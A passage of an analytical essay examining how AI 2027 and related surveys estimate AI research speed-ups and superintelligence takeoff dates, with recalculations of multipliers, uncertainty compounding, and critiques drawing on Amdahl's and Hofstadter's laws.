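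The geometric mean of the five speed-ups is about 5 using each person's shortest horizon, and 4.9 using the ten-year answers where people gave them. The two means are close only because individual differences cancel out. Researcher 4 thought the company would make three years of progress ten times as fast but ten years of progress only about three times as fast, while Researchers 1 and 5 expected larger speed-ups over longer horizons.

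The interviews include arguments for both views. One researcher thought the company would use up the readily available improvements and then need more computing power to find others. Another expected a shift within three to ten years as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. This researcher thought abundant labour would greatly speed up the exploratory work around such a shift. The scenario also limits long-run progress, because a company that makes ten years of progress in three still gets only three years of growth in computing power.

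Most of the researchers thought the time needed to run experiments would be the main limit. One said that experiments at their company already had to queue for computing power. They disagreed about how much more researchers could learn from the same computing power by choosing experiments better. One thought that many people already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could do. Another thought that a few experiments are far more valuable than the rest, and that AI might pick more of those. Small experiments would benefit most from AI, since most of the work in them is writing the code, but some methods only work at large scale.

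Forethought found all five people through its professional networks. It considers their views most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick AI progress over the next decade.

#### Adding up the separate gains

The interviewers also asked about four specific gains: experiments without bugs, better-designed experiments, smaller experiments where possible, and better allocation of staff and computing power. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, the separate gains multiply to an average of about 14, nearly three times the direct answer of 5. They weren't surprised, because the researchers were uncertain and had little time to think.

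But the gap doesn't appear in every interview. Only three people put a number on all four gains. Researcher 1's multiply to 1.9, close to that person's direct answers, while Researcher 5's multiply to about 1.5, well below Researcher 5's direct answers. Researcher 3's multiply to at least 400, against a direct answer of 20. Most of the figures are also speed-ups for the experimental part of a project, so multiplying them doesn't give a speed-up for research as a whole.

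Kokotajlo and Lifland listed the ways a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would speed up research and multiplied their guesses for each. They got a progress multiplier of 417, with a 90% interval of 130 to 1,900, and set it aside because it felt too high. But they based their multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder (SC) on a similar list, which gave 5.8. They acknowledged that the implausible SAR result was a reason to suspect that the SC figure was also too high.

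### How an answer of 5 became a multiplier of 25

For the SAR, they relied instead on two calculations that start from survey answers:

| | Starting from the five interviews | Starting from the polls on computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figure | 5 | 7 |
| Count software progress only | × 2 | – |
| Add 30 times as many workers | – | × 3 |
| Make every worker as good as the best | × 2.5 | × 2.5 |
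| Allow for less variety among the workers | – | × about 0.5 |
| Result | 24 | 26 |

The single figures in the first column multiply to 25, but Kokotajlo and Lifland combined whole ranges and got 24.

The interviewees estimated the pace of all AI progress, but the progress multiplier covers only software progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of current progress to growth in training compute, which the copies wouldn't speed up. If software progress speeds up by a factor of m, overall progress speeds up by a factor of (m + 1)/2. An overall speed-up of 5 requires m = 9, which they approximated by doubling 5 to 10.

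The factor of 2.5 comes from a survey of friends. Between November 2024 and March 2025, eight current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind compared two versions of their company, one where everyone was as good as the best person there and one where everyone was as good as the median. Their median answer was that research would go 6.25 times faster in the first version. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 before they saw the answers.

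A real company has a mix of people, so replacing them all with copies of the best would capture only part of that gain. They assumed it would capture half on a logarithmic scale, or √6.25 = 2.5. The same friends put the gain from research taste alone at 3.25. Squaring that gives about 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 for the SAR to 250 for the SIAR.

#### The polls on computing power

The second calculation starts with employees who work 30 times as fast while the company's computing power stays the same. They have a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of thought, so the forecaster needs to know how much that would slow them down.

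Two informal polls asked how computing power affects the speed of research. On Twitter, 185 people estimated how much faster they would work with ten times as much computing power. About 26% said less than 20% faster, and 37% said more than twice as fast. But the calculation depends on the effect of having less computing power, which only the other poll, of AI safety researchers on Slack, covered. The median estimate there was that research would go at 60% of its normal speed with a tenth of the computing power. That median is based on six figures from five responses, because one person gave separate figures for theoretical and experimental work.

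Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the poll's median from 60% to 40%, reasoning that frontier AI research depends more on computing power than safety research does. They extended this to a thirtieth of the computing power and got 22%, which made their starting figure about 7 (30 × 22%). The 22% is a small arithmetic error. Their formula, 0.4^(log₁₀ 30), equals 26%, which would make the starting figure almost 8. The adjustment from 60% to 40% matters much more, because keeping 60% would make the starting figure 14 and the final multiplier about 50.

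Lifland would have raised the 7 to about 10 because AI doesn't need to sleep, but Kokotajlo preferred to keep the 7, partly because the poll had asked about a much smaller change in computing power. The remaining factors are their own guesses. They got the factor of 3 for extra workers by brainstorming what the workers could do, such as watching experiments and stopping them early. Copies of one excellent researcher would share the same blind spots, and for this loss of variety they "wildly" guessed a range of roughly 0.3 to 0.95.

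#### Do the two results confirm each other?

Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the two calculations gave such similar answers, and took 25 as their forecast. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because both calculations use the same factor of 2.5 from the same eight friends. Both also replace a varied staff with copies of the best researcher, but only the polls-based calculation allows for the lost variety. Making the same allowance in the interview-based calculation would reduce its result to about 12.

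The original 5 also depends heavily on Researcher 3. The other four answers have a mean of 3.5, which would give a multiplier of about 17. The interviewees were estimating progress over several years or decades, so some had probably allowed for good ideas getting harder to find. The progress multiplier is supposed to leave that out, because human-only time already includes it. Correcting for this would raise the multiplier.

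Their 90% intervals for the two calculations, 5 to 112 and 8 to 139, reflect this uncertainty better than the close agreement does. However, the simulation behind their takeoff dates used the single figure of 25.

### Forecasters who expected slower steps

Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked for outside estimates from FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to *AI 2027*. FutureSearch's *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025) lists the four forecasters as the company's director of forecasting, who has a doctorate in AI and cognitive science; a forecaster with a background in physics and AI alignment; a mathematician with a strong record on the forecasting site Metaculus; and a superforecaster who works on AI policy. All four estimated the first step, and three estimated the second.

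| Median and range, in years | Kokotajlo and Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR, with AI help | 0.3 (0 to 0.95) | 0.55 (0 to 2.1) |
| SAR to SIAR, with AI help | 0.3 (0.04 to 56) | 1 (0.1 to 2.1) |
| SAR to SIAR, people only | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 11.5 (1.75 to 27) |

The FutureSearch forecasters expected the second step to take less time without AI than Kokotajlo and Lifland did, but over three times as long with AI's help. They must therefore have expected AI to speed up the work much less. Dividing their median human-only time by their median calendar time gives a speed-up of about 12, compared with about 60 for Kokotajlo and Lifland. This comparison is rough because a ratio of medians isn't the median ratio.

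FutureSearch also gave reasons to expect slower progress. Real-world experiments can take weeks or months to produce results, and researchers need to know a lot about their organisation and colleagues to make good trade-offs. It also argued that companies might put consumer revenue ahead of building AI for their own research, and that a slower takeoff would give governments more time to intervene.

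The FutureSearch forecasters were less worried about very long delays, though. Their range for the second step ends at 2.1 years, while Kokotajlo and Lifland's ends at 56 years. One reason may be that the FutureSearch estimates assume an SAR arrives in 2027, which would probably mean research was going well.

### The chance of a threefold acceleration

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey with eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. They invited the experts for their experience in technical research or in forecasting AI. One expert had a doctorate in computer science, another had a relevant master's degree, and three more had done machine learning research. METR warns that the eight experts don't represent AI experts in general.

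The organisers asked about "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with better methods, rather than milestones such as the SAR. It measures how much more computing power developers using the old methods would have needed to match a newer model. For example, if the newer model uses twice as much computing power and its methods are twice as efficient, effective compute has grown fourfold. They asked how likely it was that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, a threefold acceleration.

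The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought that improvements made after a model's main training were the most likely to accelerate, and that growth in computing power was unlikely to accelerate much.

The groups then reconsidered the question on the assumption that AI had passed various tests:

- **Month-long projects.** If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended research projects lasting a month, the experts' median would be 20.5% and the superforecasters' 18%.
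- **Day-long tasks.** If AI beat people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day, neither group would learn much, because many of them already expected this by 2027.
- **Replacing researchers.** If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts would consider a threefold acceleration more likely than not. Some of the superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

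The first result almost removed the disagreement, but almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. The experts either already expected AI to manage month-long projects or thought that this alone would not speed up progress much.

The third condition is the closest to *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a software multiplier of 25 would make overall progress about 13 times as fast, well above the threefold threshold. The experts in this panel were far from certain of even a threefold acceleration, although "can replace researchers" doesn't necessarily mean 30 times as many researchers, each working 30 times as fast.

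The groups also disagreed about the consequences. They estimated the chances of four extreme events, including global energy use doubling or halving within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' medians were all above 18%, and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. The gap remained when both groups assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that human-level AI had arrived. The superforecasters were split on this, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent such extreme events.

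METR calls some of the summary figures fragile because participants' answers to several questions differed by factors of hundreds or more. Participants also seem to have understood some of the concepts differently. The organisers checked participants' accuracy on unrelated general-knowledge questions, which Colson and Cooke consider a poor test of expertise.

### Does automating AI research need a breakthrough?

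In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers from companies, non-profits and universities how far AI would automate their own work within five years. Two expected AI to write code and run experiments from a plain description, which could automate half or more of what they did. Two expected only modest help, and one described a productivity gain of 20–50% as an extremely optimistic upper limit. The other four expected useful assistants that would fully automate few tasks. Most of them stressed that they had little confidence in their predictions.

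They agreed much more about which work AI would take over first. All eight thought engineering, such as coding and debugging, would drive automation over those five years. Coming up with hypotheses mattered as much as engineering but seemed to take relatively little of their time. Owen also showed them sample tasks, such as replacing one component of a model with a more efficient version and measuring the result. Six thought AI that could do such tasks unaided would automate a substantial share of their hours, but six doubted AI would be able to do them soon.

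In a larger study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) examined possible obstacles to full automation. In August and September 2025, they invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed. They found seven of the 25 through published papers, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and other interviewees' recommendations. Eleven worked or had worked at a leading AI company, and nine were academics.

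In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) counts 12 of the 21 people with a clear view as expecting current trends to continue until AI matches human AI researchers. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected fundamental obstacles that would require new ideas. Those who thought a breakthrough was needed suggested that AI lacked memory, creativity, research taste or the ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. A doctoral student pointed out that nobody can reliably recognise field-changing ideas in advance, which makes it hard to train AI to produce them.

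Nine of the 21 interviewees (43%) expected large obstacles, while Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 30% chance to a scientific obstacle between the superhuman coder (SC) and the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). These figures aren't directly comparable, because a share of interviewees isn't a probability, and some of the obstacles could delay the SC itself, which Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed would already exist. The interviewers also didn't ask how long people would need to make any particular breakthrough, so the answers can't replace the guess of two to fifteen years.

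Expecting AI to match human researchers is also different from expecting a rapid takeoff. Only two interviewees clearly rejected the idea that AI could keep improving itself, but 16 expressed doubt at some point that the improvements would compound.

#### Why company researchers and academics disagree

According to Field, the interviewees offered three explanations. People who believe in the technology are more likely to take jobs at AI companies. Once there, they see progress before outsiders do and remember earlier objections that turned out to be wrong. The companies also need to impress investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. One doctoral student also told Field and colleagues that academics who raise these scenarios risk being mocked as crackpots, and a researcher at a leading company said academics avoid the subject for fear of losing funding.

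If early access to results explains the split, a forecaster should give more weight to company researchers, but if self-selection or hype explains it, those researchers may all be overconfident for the same reason. The interviews don't show which explanation is right, but they do show that the choice of panel matters. The five people who imagined a company of copies and the eight friends behind the factor of 2.5 had all worked at leading AI companies, and academics might have given lower figures.

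The counts are approximate. The sample wasn't random, and one person developed the themes without anyone else checking them. Field and colleagues also used Anthropic's Claude to sort people's positions for the paper's charts.

### What Anthropic's staff have said about its models

Everyone in these studies was judging AI that didn't exist yet. Anthropic has also surveyed small groups of its staff about models they were already using, and published some of the results in system cards, which it releases with new models to describe their abilities and risks.

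Anthropic asked 16 staff members whether Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five didn't choose "unlikely", the lowest option. After contacting those five, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the standard.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several problems with this survey. The lowest option covered every probability below 50%, so someone who chose it could have meant 1% or 49%. Anthropic told staff in the survey that it would use the results to decide whether the model had reached a risk threshold, and the key table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which could have biased the result downwards.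 One of the five never gave a direct answer. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the others hard. It agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence.

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, in 2026. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four saw a 50% chance of this after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic did not follow up with the respondents this time, though it suspected a follow-up discussion would have lowered these numbers.

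Staff also estimated how much more productive the model made them, compared with using no AI. The geometric mean of their estimates was about fourfold. Anthropic nevertheless estimated that overall AI progress was less than twice as fast, because researchers still have to test promising ideas with large amounts of computing power. It calculated that doubling the pace of progress would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger, or about fortyfold.

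Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can tell what "4" means. It could mean that AI is as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. It could also mean that Anthropic would need four times as many staff without AI, which would be a much smaller gain. Or it could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, although employees might have skipped some of it if AI hadn't made it easy.

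On the first meaning, Redwood Research's low-confidence guess was about 1.55. It estimated that the speed of software progress rises with the speed of labour to the power of 0.55, and that software accounts for two-thirds of AI progress. On those estimates, staff who really worked four times as fast would multiply the pace of overall progress by about ⅔ × 4^0.55 + ⅓, or roughly 1.75. Doubling the pace would require staff to work about 5.3 times as fast, rather than 40. The two organisations disagree both about how much AI is helping and about how much help it would take to double the pace of progress.

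More careful surveys could settle part of this. In May 2026, METR (2026) asked people separately about the speed of their work and the value of what they produced. Anthropic could also survey more of its staff; 132 of its engineers and researchers took part in an earlier study of how they use Claude. Claude Mythos 5 was the next model to set a new high on Anthropic's capability index. Anthropic based its assessment of the model on daily use, the trend in test scores and unpublished internal measures, and did not list a staff survey among its reasons.

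## How uncertainty about each step compounds into a takeoff date

A forecaster estimates the takeoff date by dividing each step's human-only time by its progress multiplier and adding up the results. In *AI 2027*, this turns more than a century of human research into about a year. The calculation is short enough to redo by hand, which makes it easier to see which guesses the date depends on.

### From a century of research to a year

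Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the multiplier rises exponentially during each step, from its value at one milestone to its value at the next. Suppose it rises from m₁ to m₂ over a step with a human-only time of H years. When a share s of the work is done, the multiplier is m₁(m₂/m₁)^s, and the next small piece of work takes its human-only time divided by that multiplier. Adding up all the pieces gives

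calendar time = H × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

For the step from SC to SAR, H is 4 years and the multiplier rises from 5 to 25. The formula gives 4 × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln 5, or 0.4 years. Allowing for the 15% chance that the step takes no time lowers the median to about 0.34 years, or four months.

The average speed-up over this step is only about 10, because the speed-up stays near the lower multiplier for most of that time. The first half of the work takes 69% of the time.

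| Step | Human-only time in years (median and 80% interval) | Multiplier | Average speed-up | Median calendar time | Date the step ends (median and 80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of 0 | 5 to 25 | 10 | 0.3 years | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 64 | 0.3 years | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
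| SIAR to ASI | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 590 | 0.16 years | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

The dates assume that an SC exists in March 2027 and that the company gets no extra computing power for training.

The last step contains about 80% of the human work but takes only two months, because AI by then speeds up research several hundredfold. The step from SC to SAR contains about 3% of the human work but takes over 40% of the calendar time. The central forecast therefore depends heavily on the multiplier of 5 and the four years that the SC to SAR step would take people without AI. It depends much less on whether the last step would take them 95 years or 150.

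Kokotajlo and Lifland give an 80% interval of 0.04 to 56 years for the calendar time from SAR to SIAR, but the 56 is probably a misprint. The upper end of their human-only interval, 380 years, converts to about 6 calendar years. A 10% chance of needing more than 56 years would also push the upper end of their interval for the SIAR date into the 2080s, and they put it in 2034. If the correct figure is 6, their upper bound is about three times FutureSearch's 2.1 years, and the two groups disagreed much less about long delays than the printed figures suggest.

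### How one guess grows

Kokotajlo and Lifland had little evidence about the time from SAR to SIAR, so they extrapolated from the gap in skill between an automated median researcher and an SAR. By definition, the gap between an SAR and an SIAR is twice as large. They assumed that each doubling of all the research effort so far multiplies AI's research skill by the same factor, so closing the larger gap takes twice as many doublings.

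They put the total effort up to the automated median researcher at about 10 years of research at the 2025 pace. If people need another 5 years to reach an SAR, the total grows from 10 to 15, a factor of 1.5. Reaching an SIAR means multiplying by 1.5 twice more, which brings the total to 33.75 years and makes the step 18.75 years long. In general, if people need x years to get from the median researcher to an SAR, the step from SAR to SIAR takes them

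(10 + x)³/100 − (10 + x) years

When x is small, this is about twice x. When x is large, it grows roughly with the cube of x.

The same reasoning applies to the step from SIAR to ASI. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that this jump is 1.5 times as big as the one from SAR to SIAR, with an 80% interval of 0.3 to 7.5 times. The table shows the results for the low, middle and high values in their 80% interval for x, with the last jump held at 1.5.

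| Median researcher to SAR (x) | SAR to SIAR | SIAR to ASI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.3 years | 4.4 years |
| 5 years | 19 years | 80 years |
| 25 years | 390 years | 18,000 years |

A 25-fold range for x becomes a 170-fold range for the next step and a 4,000-fold range for the one after that. If x is 25 and the last jump is 7.5 times as big, the formula gives about 60 billion years. Few simulation runs combine such extreme values, so the published upper bound is lower, at a million years. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought even that was probably too high, though they could imagine software progress nearly stopping if the supply of chips never grew.

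The amplification also makes disagreements about diminishing returns very important. Forecasters often describe these returns with a number r, which is how many times AI's research skill doubles for each doubling of total effort. The central case of *AI 2027* implies an r of about 4. Tom Davidson, whose 2023 economic model of takeoff makes a similar assumption, used 2 as a best guess in 2022 and later lowered it to 1.2. Keeping everything else in the calculation the same, the step from SAR to SIAR would take:

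- 19 human-only years and about 0.3 calendar years if r is 4
- 89 human-only years and about 1.4 calendar years if r is 2
- 520 human-only years and about 8 calendar years if r is 1.2

Kokotajlo and Lifland defend the higher figure by arguing that Davidson underestimates progress. He mostly measures how much less computing power new algorithms need to match an old system, which can miss abilities that the old algorithms would never have reached with any amount of computing power. Similarly, Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years without matching the best chess programs. Davidson doubles his estimate to allow for this, but Kokotajlo and Lifland think doubling isn't enough. They admit that this kind of progress is harder to measure, so for now the choice between 4 and 1.2 is largely a matter of judgement.

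The AI Futures Project's later model is also very sensitive to diminishing returns. Lifland explained on AXRP that it compares two quantities, both measured in powers of ten. M is how much research effort grows, through better research taste, when software becomes ten times as efficient. β is how much total research must grow to make software ten times as efficient. If M is larger than β, each improvement arrives faster than the one before. If M is smaller, progress slows down unless the company gets more computing power.

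Suppose M/β is 1.2. Each doubling of total research then takes about 13% less time than the previous one, so the eleventh takes a quarter as long as the first. If M/β is 0.8, the eleventh takes four times as long as the first. A modest disagreement about the ratio can therefore lead to disagreement about whether takeoff happens at all without more chips. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the model, reports simulated outcomes ranging from a takeoff lasting months to one that fizzles out.

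### Why the medians don't add up

The three median calendar times in *AI 2027* sum to about nine and a half months, but the forecast's median for the whole takeoff is 13 months. The two figures are consistent because, when steps can take much longer than their medians, the median of the total is usually longer than the sum of the medians.

Suppose a builder has to renovate a kitchen and then a bathroom. Each job has a 60% chance of taking one month and a 40% chance of taking ten, so the median for each is one month. But the chance that both take one month is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. In the other 64% of cases at least one job takes ten months, so the median for the two jobs together is 11 months, even though their separate medians add up to two.

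The last step of *AI 2027* has the same effect. The step's median length is two months, but including it moves the median date by five months, from November 2027 to April 2028, because it has a substantial chance of taking far longer. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), Steve Newman, a software engineer, was puzzled that the forecast's graph for ASI seemed to fall to zero around 2032 even though its upper bound was after 2100. A commenter explained that the curve stays just above zero, at less than 1% a year, for a very long time. Those small probabilities add up to a more than 10% chance that ASI arrives after 2100.

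The difference between the median dates for two milestones is not necessarily the median time between them. On AXRP, Lifland gave a median of 2032 for the automated coder and 2035 for AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task. Those dates are three years apart, but his median for the time between the two milestones is about 1.25 years.

#### When steps run late together

Correlation between the steps changes the total again. If the builder's two jobs depend on the same wiring, both may run late if it is bad, or both may go quickly. With perfect correlation, the total has a 60% chance of being two months and a 40% chance of being 20. The median falls from 11 months to two, while the chance of the worst outcome rises from 16% to 40%. A forecaster who wrongly treats the jobs as independent will overestimate the median and underestimate the chance of the worst outcome.

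Kokotajlo and Lifland did include some correlation. They set it at 0.8 between the time humans alone would need to get from SC to SAR and the time from the median researcher to SAR, which determines the length of the next step. At that correlation, if one of these times exceeds its 90th percentile, the other has a better than even chance of doing the same, compared with 10% if they were independent.

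The errors in the estimates for different steps are probably strongly correlated. For example, if today's training methods are worse at teaching research taste than Kokotajlo and Lifland believe, every step that needs better research taste will probably take longer than they estimated.

Forecasters can avoid errors from adding or subtracting medians by simulating the whole takeoff and reporting probabilities for the total. The AI Futures Project did this in December 2025, and with Lifland's parameters its model gave a 26% chance of getting from the automated coder to ASI within one year and a 43% chance within three. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He thought unknown errors in the model would tend to make the actual takeoff slower than predicted, but he found the reasons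 to expect a faster one stronger. On AXRP he put his median at two years and his 80th percentile at about ten. Some of the difference from *AI 2027*'s one year arises because the automated coder is a weaker starting point than the SC.

### Uncertainty in the multipliers

The wide date ranges in *AI 2027* come only from uncertainty about how long each step would take human researchers without AI help. The simulation treats the AI research speedups of 5, 25, 250 and 2,000 times as exact, which Kokotajlo and Lifland list among the forecast's limitations.

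The effect of adding the missing uncertainty is easy to estimate for the step from SC to SAR. Calendar time is human-only time divided by the speed-up, so on a log scale the two errors add. The calculation that started from the five interviews gave a 90% interval of 5 to 112 for the SAR's multiplier, which corresponds to a standard deviation of ln(112/5) / 3.29, or about 0.95. The human-only time has a standard deviation of 0.74. If the average speed-up during the step is as uncertain as the SAR's multiplier, and the two errors are independent, the combined standard deviation is

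√(0.74² + 0.95²) ≈ 1.20

The 80% interval then extends a factor of 4.7 on either side of the median, instead of 2.6. Setting aside the 15% chance of zero time, the interval was two months to one year and is now one month to almost two years.

The errors may not be independent. A forecaster who is too optimistic about AI may underestimate how long the work would take humans and overestimate how much AI speeds it up, and both mistakes make the forecast takeoff too fast. If the two errors had a correlation of −0.5 on the log scale, the interval would extend by a factor of about 6.6 in each direction. But the errors can also offset each other. One commenter on Newman's post thought *AI 2027*'s multipliers were too high and its human-only times somewhat too long, and on balance expected a somewhat slower takeoff, with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

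An error in the SAR's multiplier carries over to the later steps, because the SIAR's multiplier of 250 is ten times the SAR's 25, and ASI's 2,000 is eight times the SIAR's. The table below adds up the median times in years, with those ratios and the SC's multiplier of 5 held fixed.

| SAR multiplier | SC to SAR | SAR to SIAR | SIAR to ASI | Sum of medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
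| 12 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 25 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 112 | 0.2 | 0.1 | under 0.1 | 0.3 |

The figure of 12 is roughly what the interviews imply after allowing for the copies' lack of variety, and the figure of 50 is what the polls on computing power imply without Kokotajlo and Lifland's downward adjustment. Either change is easy to defend, and together they give a range of six to 17 months, even with the human-only times left unchanged.

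More generally, Newman thought readers should have much less confidence in the forecast than in any one of the many intuitive guesses behind it, because the guesses are mostly "in serial rather than parallel". That is right for guesses that are multiplied or divided. If three independent factors are each uncertain by a factor of 1.9 in either direction, their product is uncertain by a factor of 3. By contrast, adding independent steps reduces the relative uncertainty, because a long step often offsets a short one. If three such steps have the same average length, and each has a standard deviation of 50% of that average, the standard deviation of their total is only 29% of its average. *AI 2027* adds only three steps, and each one contains a long chain of factors.

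Other forecasters have started to include this uncertainty. METR's *Simpler AI timelines model* (2026) draws every parameter at random from a range, including how much AI was already speeding up research in January 2026 (between 1.33 and 2 times). However, it uses triangular distributions, which give no probability to values outside the chosen range, so its simulations would never include a speed-up of 1.2, even if that were the true value.

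### Amdahl's law

Newman mainly objected that multipliers in the hundreds or thousands may be impossible. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole can go. If 1% of the work continues at its old pace, the whole process can't go more than 100 times faster, even if the other 99% takes no time. By this reasoning, at most 20% of AI research can stay at human speed if the multiplier is 5. The limit is 4% for a multiplier of 25, 0.4% for 250 and 0.05% for 2,000.

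Besides running experiments, people doing AI research collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety. Newman expected some of this other work to be hard to automate. He pointed out that the law often causes trouble for engineers who are only trying to double a system's speed.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had already replied to a version of this argument in their forecast. They described an AI that is very good at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out. Even if carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time, this AI could more than double the pace of progress by picking much more informative experiments, so that researchers need fewer of them. Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to a factor of two only if researchers still needed the same number of experiments. Newman answered that AI research has too many different parts for gains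 in one to make up for delays in all the others. He also expected good judgement about experiments to be among the last skills AI would acquire.

Commenters on Newman's post settled part of the dispute by returning to the definitions. Newman had read "superhuman AI researcher" (SAR) as an AI that does what people with that job title do. Ryan Greenblatt replied that each milestone refers to the AI's weakest important skill. An SAR has to outperform the best people at whatever would otherwise hold research back, and it works 30 times as fast. Newman had described a case in which AI doesn't help with 1% of the work, which limits the speed-up to 100 times. If AI does that 1% only as well as people but 30 times as fast, the limit rises to 3,000 times.

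In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman withdrew the objection in its original form, but added that the broader definitions might lengthen his estimates of the time to each milestone. This is a serious problem for the forecast, because its four-year estimate for the step from SC to SAR has to cover every activity that could slow research. That estimate is based on training tasks, computing power and a possible scientific obstacle, without going through those activities. Lifland thinks this matters less than Newman does, because Lifland sees research taste as the key skill and expects it to carry over from one kind of research to another.

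#### Where the law still applies

Amdahl's law limits the speedup more at the start of takeoff, when people still choose the experiments and interpret the results. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder (SC) makes coding about 100 times faster. If faster coding were the only benefit, coding would have to take up 81% of research time for research as a whole to go five times faster.

They get to 5 by counting ways in which abundant coding would save computing power. A company could give all its computing power to its most important project for a while, because the next experiment would be ready as soon as the last one finished. They guess this saves a factor of 1.5 to 3. Running smaller experiments saves another factor of 1.2 to 2, as does catching bugs and stopping failed runs early. More elaborate experiments contribute a factor of 1.1 to 1.5, and the copies' shared blind spots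 might reduce the gain by up to 20%.

Each guess is plausible, but the gains may overlap. Stopping an experiment early saves less computing power if the company has already made the experiment smaller. If the SC's multiplier were 2 instead of 5, the step from SC to SAR would take almost nine months instead of five. Lifland recalled that in the AI Futures Project's later model, even unlimited coding labour alone speeds up research only about 15-fold.

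Computing power is the main limit at the later milestones. One commenter on Newman's post imagined a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all working 1,000 times faster. Pure mathematics would probably advance more than 1,000 times faster, assuming it needs no computing power. AI research needs computing power for experiments, so its speedup would depend on how much more an AI could learn from the same chips.

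The commenter guessed that the median employee of an AI company is ten times worse at using computing power than the best one. An AI that exceeds the best employee by twice that gap would be 100 times better, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland use a factor of about 10 for the SIAR. Both figures assume that better research taste keeps improving results far beyond the human range, which nobody has yet been able to test.

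Another comment tried to make large speed-ups more intuitive by imagining the reverse, an AI company with OpenAI's computing power but only 300 employees, all mediocre and thinking 100 times more slowly than normal. That company would surely progress much more slowly than OpenAI, so perhaps faster and better researchers could progress much more quickly. Newman found this helpful but still suspected that activities outside the usual cycle of experiments would get in the way. The comparison also shows only that labour matters when there is too little of it. Adding researchers to a fully staffed company would not give it more computing power, which could still limit its progress.

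### Hofstadter's law

Newman also appealed to Hofstadter's law, the adage that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's law into account. People can't foresee all the complications in a large project, and building ASI would be a very large one.

One commenter replied that unforeseen delays cancel out in the multiplier because they would slow down both people and AI. That may be true of the ratio, but the commenter accepted that such delays would still lengthen the human-only times. One of the forecast's writers agreed that the law is basically the planning fallacy and that the criticism was reasonable to the extent that their method resembles planning.

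The way the steps depend on each other makes this bias worse. Suppose the human-only times from SC to SAR and from the median researcher to SAR both turned out 64% longer than estimated, as the theses in Buehler, Griffin and Ross's study did on average. The central estimates would change as follows:

- SC to SAR would rise from 4 human-only years to 6.5.
- SAR to SIAR would rise from 19 to 42.
- SIAR to ASI would rise from 80 to about 300.

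An error of 64% in the inputs would raise the sum of the calendar times from about nine months to 21, even if the multipliers stayed the same.

The best argument against adding such a correction is that AI forecasters have often overestimated how long progress would take. In the same discussion, one of the forecast's writers said their median for human-level AI had moved from about 2060 to about 2031 in three years. Adding extra time for Hofstadter's law would have made the old forecast worse. Newman accepted this as evidence, but argued that recent progress had also revealed more of the work that remains, because AI that does very well on tests still struggles with messier real tasks.

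Both points can be true because they concern different quantities. The writer's old forecast was a calendar date for human-level AI, and faster growth in investment or computing power can bring that date forward without changing the human-only time. A forecaster could therefore have predicted too late a date while underestimating how much work people would need to do.

### Too many stages

Breaking a forecast into steps can also make it too pessimistic. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to less than 2% overall. *Multiple-Stage Fallacy* recounts that by late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination, while Silver's figures for the last two stages implied at most 25%.

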